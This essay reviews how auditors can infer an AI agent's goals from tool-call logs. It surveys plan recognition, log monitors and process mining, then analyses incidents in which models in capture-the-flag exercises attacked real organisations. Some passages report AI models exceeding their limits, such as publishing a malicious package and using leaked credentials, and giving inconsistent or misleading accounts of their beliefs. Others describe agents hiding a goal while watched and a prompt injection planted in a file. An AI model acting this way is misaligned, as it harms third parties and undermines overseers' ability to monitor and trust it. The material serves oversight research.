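Other researchers have dropped further assumptions. Keren, Gal and Karpas's 2020 survey, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, describes extensions that include actions with random outcomes and a measure that weights goals by their prior probability. In some, the observer asks the agent questions or changes its surroundings to make it reveal its goal. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the assumption that the agent acts efficiently with a model of how it actually behaves.

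### Separating aims from ways of choosing

All these methods assume something about how the agent chooses its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot derive such assumptions from behaviour alone.

They assume an observer who knows the agent's complete *policy* π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation. This is far more than any log contains. The observer cannot see the reward function R, which describes how much the agent values each action in each situation, or the planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. Among all the pairs (p, R) for which p(R) = π, the observer must find the one that the agent actually has.

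The first step of the argument is that every reward function R fits the agent's policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Watching the agent for longer would not help, because the observer already knows everything it would do.

The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

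- The agent wants nothing and follows the policy as a fixed script.
- The agent wants only to do what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a few instructions beyond the policy, and any other pair must also contain enough information to generate the policy.

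An agent with planner p and reward R follows the same policy as an agent with reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of every reward. For example, an agent that repairs files because it wants the tests to pass behaves the same as one that wants them to fail but always chooses the worst way to achieve this. A program needs only a short extra instruction to reverse both the reward and the planner.

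Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe many specific human biases. This is the weakest step in their argument. A complicated pair may still be the simplest way to generate complicated behaviour. Even if it is, simplicity would give the observer little reason to prefer this pair to its reversed version.

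They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Even fairly weak assumptions can make a difference. In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, β = 1 made REPAIR the more likely goal after "list, read, edit, test". With β = −1, which describes an agent that prefers wasteful plans, the same formula gives REPORT a probability of 57%. An observer can rule out this second reading by assuming only that β is positive.

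Stronger assumptions allow more precise conclusions. Suppose the agent chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula, and the observer knows how actions affect the world and how much the agent discounts future rewards. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then determines the reward function except for a "potential". This is a bonus that the agent in effect gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

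The observer may not even need to know how rational the agent is. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows how to infer both the rewards and the degree of rationality in certain competitive games. The observer has to fix the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the rewards and the randomness leaves the players' behaviour unchanged. The players' choices also can't be entirely random, and each feature of the reward must have a separate effect on their behaviour.

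An observer who knows the goal of a fully rational agent may still not know its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its current patients, and must then treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%, while under the other the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who does not know which model the AI has learned cannot predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when past behaviour can rule out at least one option. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the earlier data.

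### What this means for plan libraries

A plan library is also an assumption about how agents pursue their goals. For any log and any goal, a designer can write a library in which the goal explains the log, by adding a method that breaks the goal down into exactly the logged actions. The designer could also swap the names REPAIR and REPORT throughout the example library. Both versions would allow the same logs, so nobody could tell from a log which version was right.

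An observer can still test other parts of a library. The example library does not allow an edit without an earlier read, so a log with such an edit would be evidence against it. Logs can therefore provide evidence about which actions belong together and in what order, but not that the agent values the outcome the designer named the task after. An observer who only wants to predict the next action does not need the name, because both versions of the library predict a test after "list, read, edit". Similarly, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in economics and machine learning, some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances hold even when the data do not determine the agent's preferences.

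### An agent stopped early

Suppose somebody switches off the agent after "list, read". The actions that would have shown which plan it was following never took place, so a faster algorithm would not help. The observer could restart the agent from the same state and watch it continue, but an agent that chooses partly at random might not do what it would have done the first time. If the agent had reached "list, read, edit", the log would have been longer than the wcd and only REPAIR would have fit.

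With an HTN library, the search for ways to complete the other goals may never end, so the observer may be unable to tell that an unfinished log was sufficient.

### Two goals served by the same steps

Suppose the agent may also have the combined goal BOTH, for which it inspects the file once, then carries out the repair and sends the report. This raises the example library's wcd from 2 to 4, because "list, read, edit, test" is a complete repair and also the beginning of a plan for BOTH. The observer can tell which goal the agent has by seeing a send or learning that the agent has finished.

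If two goals require exactly the same actions, an observer cannot tell from the log which one the agent is pursuing. An agent might repair a file because it wants the program to work, because it wants the user's approval, or for both reasons. To distinguish these goals, the observer needs a situation in which they call for different actions, such as a fault that the user would never notice. If the agent may have many goals at once, inferring them can also be computationally hard.

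### An agent that imitates another plan

An agent that wants to hide its goal may choose actions that suggest a different one, even if this takes extra steps. How long it can do so depends partly on how many extra steps it can take, as in the airport example. The calculations that help a designer lower the wcd can also help an agent keep its goal ambiguous, as Keren and colleagues note in their survey.

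An agent must stop imitating another plan to achieve a goal that requires an action outside that plan. In the example library, an agent with the goal REPORT can carry out an entire repair first, but it cannot complete the report without a send. If the log records every action, the observer will eventually see that a repair alone does not explain the log.

But the agent may be willing to postpone that action for as long as somebody is watching. While it waits, its log is the same as that of an agent with no hidden goal, so watching for longer does not help. The observer would have to make the agent lose something by waiting, or find evidence other than its actions.

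## From an AI agent's tool-call log to a hierarchy of tasks

Each entry in a real agent log usually records the name of the tool the agent called, such as "read" or "edit", along with the arguments it supplied, the result and the time. The entry for a file read, for example, may contain the file's path and full text. Some logs also include the agent's visible reasoning, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it acts.

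*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how to record, organise and draw conclusions from such logs. It distinguishes five kinds of content: the context of an action (such as which agent took it), its inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. Fewer logging systems record reasoning and permissions than the other kinds. Software can copy a tool's inputs and results automatically, but it can record reasoning only if the agent writes it out.

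A log may also lack the details that make recognition easier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard still in development, makes it optional to record the messages to and from a model. These messages contain the tool arguments and results, and are likely to include sensitive information. Without these messages, an auditor may see ten reads and an edit but no file names, which leaves 5,120 explanations instead of 512 in the earlier example.

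The standard's fields for a model call do not include the agent's goal, and neither do the fields for creating an agent in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The log may still contain the task given to the agent, in the user's message or the agent's instructions, but recording these is optional.

Many logs link each operation to the one that started it. These links form a tree, but it usually differs from the tree of tasks. If one agent lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, all four calls appear directly under the entry that started the agent, and no entry groups the list and the read into an inspection. If the agent hands the inspection to a second agent, those two calls appear under the second agent's entry, which corresponds to the INSPECT task. How much of the hierarchy an auditor can see therefore depends on how the work was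 divided among agents. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems record interactions between agents less consistently than they record individual calls.

Most logging systems run inside the agent's software, where the context of each action is easy to record. A few collect data from outside, such as AgentSight, which monitors the agent's network traffic and its use of the operating system and so can detect activity that the agent's log omits. Somebody then has to match this activity to the agent's actions. Few systems combine inside and outside records. Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded.

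An observer also has to decide which action each call represents, since a command-line call may list a folder, change a file or run a test. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 runs of three coding agents, totalling 2,822 steps. They sorted the calls into eight categories, such as exploring, generating a fix and running tests. They could classify some calls by the tool's name but had to inspect others by hand, and 8.3% fitted no category.

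### Learning a library from past runs

An agent built on a language model usually has no written plan library, because the model chooses each step as it goes. An observer could try to learn a library from past runs if those runs are regular enough. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2026) measured this regularity across 6,014 tool calls from 322 runs of an agent that carried out simulated science experiments.

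They calculated the entropy of the next tool, which measures in bits how hard it is to predict. It was 3.50 bits for an observer who knew only how often the agent used each tool, 2.52 bits for one who also knew the previous call, and 1.93 bits for one who knew the previous two. These values correspond to an even choice among about eleven, six and four tools. Some pairs were much more predictable. For example, the agent followed 88.7% of its `go_to` calls with `look_around`.

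Such regularity helps an observer predict the next call, but it limits how much the observer can learn about the goal from that call. Once the observer knows the log so far, the name of the next tool can add at most about 1.93 bits of information on average. For example, a `look_around` that follows almost every `go_to` adds very little. The call's arguments may add more information than the tool's name does.

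Even perfectly regular runs do not determine the library. Suppose the only runs are the four complete plans of the example library. A learner can see that "list, read" and "read" occur in the same places, before "edit, test" and before "send", and introduce the task INSPECT to cover both. Two libraries are then possible. One has two goals, REPAIR and REPORT, that both begin with INSPECT. The other has a single goal, which consists of INSPECT followed by a task FINISH, done as either "edit, test" or "send". Both libraries allow the same four plans, and the methods of each contain eight steps in total, so a learner that prefers short libraries still can't choose between them. The runs therefore don't show whether repairing and reporting are different goals or different ways to complete the same one.

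### TraceAegis: levels of tools

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns a structure from normal runs and flags later runs that depart from it, without addressing the agent's goals. It uses only the order of the tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which it collects at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so it needs no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One of TraceAegis's test agents directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up the symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then queries the departments. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent may query orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis gives each tool a level based on how early it appears across all runs. The symptom lookup is at level 1, the analysis at level 2 and every department query at level 3. Tools at the same level may occur in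 any order.

The program then splits each run into units with one tool per level, such as "look up, analyse, orthopaedics" and "look up, analyse, psychiatry". A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For example, knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a familiar unit occurs under the wrong conditions, as when foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

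The levels constrain the order of the tools, and each tool has exactly one level. The structural check is therefore fast, because the program splits the run and looks up the units without the search that makes recognition hard when unordered steps share actions. But the scheme suits specialised tools. A coding agent may read files before an edit, after a failed test and before a report, and one level for `read` cannot represent all of these uses. The hierarchy also records only which tools come before which others, not tasks or goals.

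Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs had a new sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence that did not fit the content. They compared five language models on their own with the same models inside TraceAegis. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged runs that were abnormal with the share of abnormal runs that the detector flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

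| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The hierarchy mattered more than the learned conditions. Removing the hierarchy lowered the clinic score from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS, well below GPT-OSS's score alone. Removing the conditions lowered the scores only to 0.91 and 0.89.

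These scores come from a test where about half the runs were abnormal. For DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic runs, the reported figures imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the same error rates would produce more than 30 false alarms for every correct alarm.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. Attackers inside the company planted instructions in a file the agent would read, which made it write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences like this one, but that figure doesn't account for false alarms.

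TraceAegis treats whatever an agent does in the runs used for learning as normal. If the agent already pursued an unwanted aim in those runs, TraceAegis would learn the corresponding sequences and accept them later.

### Process mining

Process mining, which comes from research on business procedures, reconstructs a flowchart from timestamped records of many runs. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applied it to 290 runs of a three-agent calculator. Every run had the same input, a formula that uses addition, subtraction, multiplication and division once each.

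The developers instructed one agent to break the formula into operations, a second to carry them out with tools, and a manager to delegate the work without using the tools itself. The flowchart showed that the manager called the tools directly in most runs. In some runs the language model also added parentheses to the formula, which had none, so the calculating agent used a tool for evaluating them.

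In this method, the instructions serve as a rough plan library. For each branch in the flowchart, a language model searches the instructions for a passage that accounts for it. A branch without such a passage counts as unintended. For the one branch that Fournier and colleagues examined in detail, the model found a matching passage about the order of operations, but the passage did not explain why control sometimes passed from one agent to another.

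They also calculate how many runs it takes to find a rare branch. If the agent takes a branch with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of runs, an observer needs 299 runs, slightly more than the 290 in the experiment. For a branch that occurs in one run in 1,000, the observer needs about 3,000. These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in every run, whether or not somebody is testing it.

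In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, a later paper by the same group, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) use the flowcharts to correct an agent's instructions. They treat all model calls with the same instructions as one step of the process, then look for differences between successful and failed runs. This comparison misses defects present in every run, so they check for those separately. The comparison would also miss an aim that the agent pursued in every run.

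### Links between calls

Related calls may be far apart in a log, with unrelated calls between them. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts a log into a graph that shows which calls used which data. Its program links two calls if the earlier one returns an identifier, such as a filename or web address, and the later one's arguments contain it. A log of 100 calls has only 4,950 pairs to compare, so finding these links is quick.

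In the earlier log "read, read, edit, send, test", such a link would show which read belongs to the repair, because the edit names its file. It might not show which read belongs to the report, because if the agent describes a list of customers in its own words, the file and the message may have no identifier in common. AgentTrails also looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values or search terms, and lets a language model suggest changes to the graph. It keeps these links separate from the exact ones so that an auditor can give them less weight.

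The program can also merge the graphs of several runs. It groups similar calls and counts how many runs contain each link, which makes rare detours easy to spot. As a first test, Wu and colleagues have annotated 234 links in 10 logs by hand, but they describe the results only as promising, so the error rate is unknown.

Such a graph resembles a plan's ordering constraints more than its hierarchy. In one log of a physics calculation, several constants feed into an intermediate value, which two later calculations use. A physicist could divide the graph into stages, but the graph doesn't show which calls belong to the same task or what the goal is.

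### Summaries of summaries

A language model can supply the higher levels directly by describing groups of actions in words. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how Anthropic uses this approach to detect misuse of Claude models that operate a computer.

Their example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A program that judges one interaction at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because the interaction is the same in both. A long series of interactions may show the difference.

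In the first stage, a model reduces each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens that describe the user's intent and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so in the second stage the model reads many at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. In the report, the model assesses possible harm and cites typical interactions that a person can check.

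The model has instructions to flag the known harms on a list and anything else that is clearly harmful. The second instruction led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover.

Human reviewers compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy rate, a report based on 200 interactions would include about eight summaries that are not accurate enough.

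The reports on overall usage were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences, and no single passage in the log confirms or refutes a statement about a user's general purpose. Reviewers read each report and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable under this procedure. But it is better at exposing false alarms than missed cases, because reviewers have no reason to read the interactions behind a report that wrongly makes a user look harmless.

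Unlike an explanation in plan recognition, a summary may leave out actions, and there are no methods a program could check it against. If a log fits two goals equally well, the model may still describe the intent as if only one goal fit.

### Tracing one action back through the log

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know where a particular action came from. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that the answer depends on what the auditor asks about the action. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel may rest on a rule in the airline's policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's request. Their system takes an action and a question about it, and returns the step in the log where the relevant information first appeared, called the source, along with the later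 steps that carried it forward.

The system uses small models that anyone can download, so it doesn't need access to the agent's own model. It builds an alternative to the logged action that lacks the feature in question, such as continuing without that reservation number. It then measures how strongly each word in the log affects a small model's preference for the real action over the alternative. Words related to the question get extra weight, and the scores of all the words in a step determine the step's rank. This takes three passes through the model, compared with about 40 to 60 for methods that delete parts of the log and see what changes.

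The system combines three small models to produce the final answer. If they agree on the source, it accepts their choice. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their leading candidates.

The researchers wrote 1,396 benchmark questions of four types: which policy an action was based on, where a parameter came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, the combined system found the correct source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models they tested. Stronger models have appeared since. The combined system took 7.4 seconds per question, while the fastest commercial model took 10.5. The combined system recovered the exact set of intermediate steps in only about 30% of cases.

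When the researchers asked about a different aspect of the same action, the system ranked the original source much lower and the source for the new question higher.

Attribution identifies the earlier information an action rests on, while plan recognition identifies the later result it serves. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the visible history, not what happened inside the agent's model. Each benchmark question has exactly one correct source, and the system always names a step as the source. It would do so even if the agent had acted on a goal that appears nowhere in the log.

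### Logs that declare their own hierarchy

The agent could instead record the hierarchy as it acts. Each entry would then name the task that the action belongs to and the step of that task's method that it fills. Each task would have an entry too, with its method and its own place in a larger task. For the example library, such a log could look like this:

| Entry | Part of | Step | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
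| REPAIR-1 | none (goal) | none | INSPECT, edit, test |
| INSPECT-1 | REPAIR-1 | 1 | list, read |
| list | INSPECT-1 | 1 | |
| read | INSPECT-1 | 2 | |
| edit | REPAIR-1 | 2 | |
| test | REPAIR-1 | 3 | |

The numbers after the task names distinguish several repairs or inspections in the same log, which the name INSPECT alone would not do.

A program can check a completed log of this kind in four stages:

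- It follows the links upwards from every entry and confirms that they end at a goal without going round in a circle.
- It confirms that the library contains each declared method, and that exactly one entry of the right name fills each of the method's steps.
- It finds the first and last action of every task, working from the bottom up. If a method requires one step to come before another, the last action of the earlier step must precede the first action of the later one.
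- It goes through the log once and checks that the preconditions of each action held at the time.

No stage involves a search, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the log and the library, even if the library leaves every step unordered and the agent switches among a hundred jobs. The declaration pairs logged actions with steps, and plan compatibility was NP-complete because that pairing was missing. In libraries with variables, the declaration may be extremely long, as with the counter that ends in a single read.

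For an unfinished log, the program can check only the steps the agent has declared so far. Deciding whether the agent can complete its declared tasks is still an HTN planning problem, which can be undecidable.

The declaration is also only the agent's claim, and the program would accept either assignment of the two reads in "read, read, edit, send, test". More detailed rules exclude more false claims. For example, if the library requires a repair to edit the file it has read, and the log includes file names, only one assignment passes. Exact links like those AgentTrails finds could be a further check, since they come from the data rather than the agent's account.

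The timing of the agent's declaration also matters. If the agent may label its actions afterwards, it can choose any explanation that fits the whole log. If it has to declare REPAIR before it acts, a later send contradicts the declaration unless the agent also declares a report. But the agent could declare a report then and claim the need had only just arisen.

Some existing tools rely on the agent's declarations. Wang and colleagues describe one called Graph of Trace, which organises a log by the dependencies between subtasks that the agent reports, and they note that such structures depend on those reports. When a log contains no reasoning, other tools use a language model to reconstruct it, which produces a plausible account that the agent never gave.

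The visible reasoning in ordinary logs gives some evidence of how often an agent's stated purpose doesn't match its next action. Bouzenia and Pradel studied three coding agents and found mismatches in 1.4% to 3.7% of steps, depending on the agent. Mismatches were more common in failed runs. For one agent, 12 of 30 failed runs contained at least one, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs. In one case the agent said it would refine a repair that already worked, but it submitted an empty change and continued for more than 30 further steps. The agents used older models, so the rates may be different now. The study could detect only visible disagreements between the stated purpose and the action, so it would have missed any false statement that fit the action.

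## Can auditors tell what an AI agent is pursuing?

The pessimistic and optimistic arguments about whether auditors can tell what an AI agent is pursuing both rest on premises that are each true in some cases and false in others. The pessimistic argument is that auditors cannot tell, because exact plan recognition is intractable, the logs of AI agents are instances of the general problem, and auditors need the exact plan. The optimistic argument is that auditors can infer the plan from the log, because software records every action an AI agent takes and actions reveal plans.

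### The argument that auditors cannot tell

Exact plan recognition is intractable in the worst case, but the proofs use plan libraries built to encode puzzles, and ordinary problems can be much easier. For example, Höller and colleagues' planner solved nearly all its problems in the Kitchen domain, usually within seconds. However, a cooking domain with a hand-written library may be a poor guide to the work of AI agents.

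Many logs are also short. The coding runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied averaged 24 steps. If each step could belong to either of two tasks, there are about 17 million possible assignments, which a computer can check in seconds. But agents can now work for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines three logs in depth, ranging from about 1,300 to about 2,100 actions. With two choices for each of 2,000 actions, the number of assignments has 603 digits. An auditor can divide such a log and examine the parts separately, but a cut in the wrong place separates actions from the rest of their task.

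Inferring a plan from an agent's logs may be easier than the general problem, because file names and other identifiers often connect related calls. The logs may also not fit the general problem at all. The complexity results assume that the observer has a complete plan library and that the agent's actions form a valid plan or the beginning of one, but an agent built on a language model usually has no written library, and its actions may not lead to its goal.

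Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, measured how often this happens. They described 50 planning tasks to language models in ordinary words and checked every action against a hidden formal model. When agents had to act step by step through tools, the best combination of model and method completed 40% of the solvable tasks. Most failed runs ended because the agent tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of their attempts. Newer models may do better, but an auditor cannot assume that an agent can achieve its goal. In one of the incidents Anthropic describes, the test environment shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack, and the model went on looking for it. A recogniser that considers only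 achievable goals would have ruled out the goal the model was pursuing.

Without a complete library, the hardness results no longer apply directly, but the auditor also loses the ability to exclude a goal by searching the whole library with an exact algorithm and finding no plan for it. A language model that reads the log can suggest goals nobody had listed, but the auditor cannot exclude a goal just because the model didn't mention it.

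Auditors may not need to infer an agent's exact plan, because they often want to know only whether it did one kind of thing, such as reaching the internet when it should not have. Anthropic knew of four such incidents and searched about 481 million transcripts, which are logs that include the model's messages and reasoning, for more. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. A Claude model then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe, and it did not require reconstructing the agent's plan in every transcript.

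A pessimist can reply that yes-or-no questions can still be hard, as plan verification is. The scan was feasible because internet access leaves recognisable text in a transcript, but an aim may leave none. The reliability of a "no" also depends on how thorough the search was. An earlier search by Anthropic covered about 141,000 transcripts and used an AI agent to find the relevant ones. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident.

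The pessimistic argument therefore does not fully support its conclusion. No known algorithm can recover the exact plan from every log in a reasonable time, but an auditor can still answer narrower questions about particular logs, usually without a guarantee that the answer is complete.

### The argument that auditors can read off the plan

Software does not always record every action, and even a complete record of an agent's calls may leave out their consequences. In one incident, Anthropic found it hard to determine from the transcript alone whether the model had done any harm. It also had to correct its published account of the incident, which said the model had broken into several neighbouring systems, when it had tried several but gained access to only one.

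A second record, such as one of the agent's network traffic, might fill many of these gaps, but only if somebody examines it. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, although the transcript had existed all along.

Auditors can't identify an agent's plan from its actions alone when different plans produce the same log. They can reasonably expect a long log to distinguish between goals that require different actions, because an agent with a different goal would eventually have acted differently. But a long log doesn't help with beliefs, and an auditor may need to know what an agent believed to judge what it was trying to do. An agent that attacks a real company believing the company is simulated has a different aim from one that knows the company is real, even if both make the same calls.

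### What investigators could establish about four incidents

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find a secret text called the flag. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations.

The investigators knew the assigned goal from the prompts, so they mainly had to work out how the actions served it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, used about 260 actions looking for a phone number and briefly trying to obtain money. An auditor who saw only this part of the log might conclude that the model's goal was to steal. In the full transcript, these actions are the lowest level of a long hierarchy. The money was to pay for a phone number, which the model needed to register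 an email address. It needed the address to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and publish a malicious package there. The plan relied on the target of the exercise installing the package, which would give the model access to the flag.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and the prompts, actions and visible reasoning are all consistent with their having none. But this doesn't rule out a further goal, because a model with one that required the same actions would have left the same log.

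It was much harder to determine whether Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed its package, and it used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. A model that thought this was part of the exercise could have acted this way, but so could one that did not care whether it was. In its visible reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated, which seemed to settle the question. But after its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic withdrew its claim that the models had attacked real targets because of this belief. In the September assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

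To test the model's reasoning during the incident, investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the result that way for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the result as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether the system was real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the context of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

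The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility shortly after it committed to publishing the package, but by action 250 about 15% did. The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. When it admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

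### Changing the log and watching what happens

In resampling, the investigators return to a point in the transcript, edit what the model has just seen or written, and let it proceed from there. This does not rely on the model's own account. If a belief caused an action, changing the belief should change the action. The table shows how often three of the models continued, using a different measure for each. Mythos 5 counts as continuing if it took actions outside the test environment, the research model if it failed to back off within ten actions, and Claude Opus 4.7 if it had any contact with the real company's website, even reading public pages.

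| Model | Edit to the transcript | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the system is real | about 45% |
| | Explicit statement that the system is on the public internet | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | Real company's name replaced with a fictional one | 100% |
| | Reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
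| | Record showing that the company is years old | 67% |
| | Notice on the company's system that access is forbidden | 23% |
| | Note from the operator that access is forbidden | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued as often as before. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor explanation of the attack. The model was not necessarily indifferent to harm, since an explicit statement stopped it from using its original route. Momentum is another possible explanation. When the investigators reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since.

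The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the investigators replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The original transcript alone suggests a model that attacks only what it believes to be simulated. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is the case.

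Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, so there is no doubt that it believed this. The replays indicate that its behaviour depended on whether it had permission. But it is unclear whether the model had any view about permission before the investigators asked, because a question can prompt a model to form a belief that played no part in its earlier actions. In replays, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. When the investigators asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of cases, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

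The investigators also examined the models' internal activity. One tool describes this activity in words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This is consistent with an unspoken doubt that the environment was simulated, but the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

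None of the four methods is clearly the most reliable. Anthropic trusts visible reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Resampling avoids this problem, but the model may behave unrepresentatively when given an edited transcript. Language models also did much of the grading, and the staff could not check all of it. The investigators sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and more logging would not resolve this.

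### How much visible reasoning adds

The incidents are few, and the investigators chose them because something had gone wrong. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), compared three readers, all language models, across a broad set of tests. Each reader had to detect a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent had cheated. One saw only the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer, another saw only the visible reasoning, and the third saw everything.

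The score is the share of cases of the behaviour that the reader detects, multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A reader that detects 80% and flags 10% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, this score does not change just because the behaviour becomes rarer.

Several of the tests check whether the reader can tell why an agent gave an answer. Suppose an agent picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 matching answers, or about 71%, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give a reader full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least this share of matching answers. Other tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods, and the reader has to find evidence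 that the agent used one of them. These tests come closest to plan recognition, because a correct answer can look the same whichever method produced it.

Readers, all of them OpenAI models, did much better on average when they saw only the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and generally did best when they saw everything. Longer reasoning also tended to help. But seeing the reasoning was not always better than seeing the actions. In one set of tests, the agent's tools failed and it falsely reported completing its task. Such a lie needs no planning, and in some cases the reasoning contained no sign of it. The readers may also have found the agents' reasoning easier to interpret when it came from other OpenAI models.

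In two sets of tests, some apparent errors arose because the scoring depended on what the agent achieved rather than what it was trying to do. The agent had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. Readers often raised an alarm when it tried and failed, and this was scored as a false alarm. An auditor interested in the agent's aims would count it as correct. Guan and colleagues removed some of these cases from the results.

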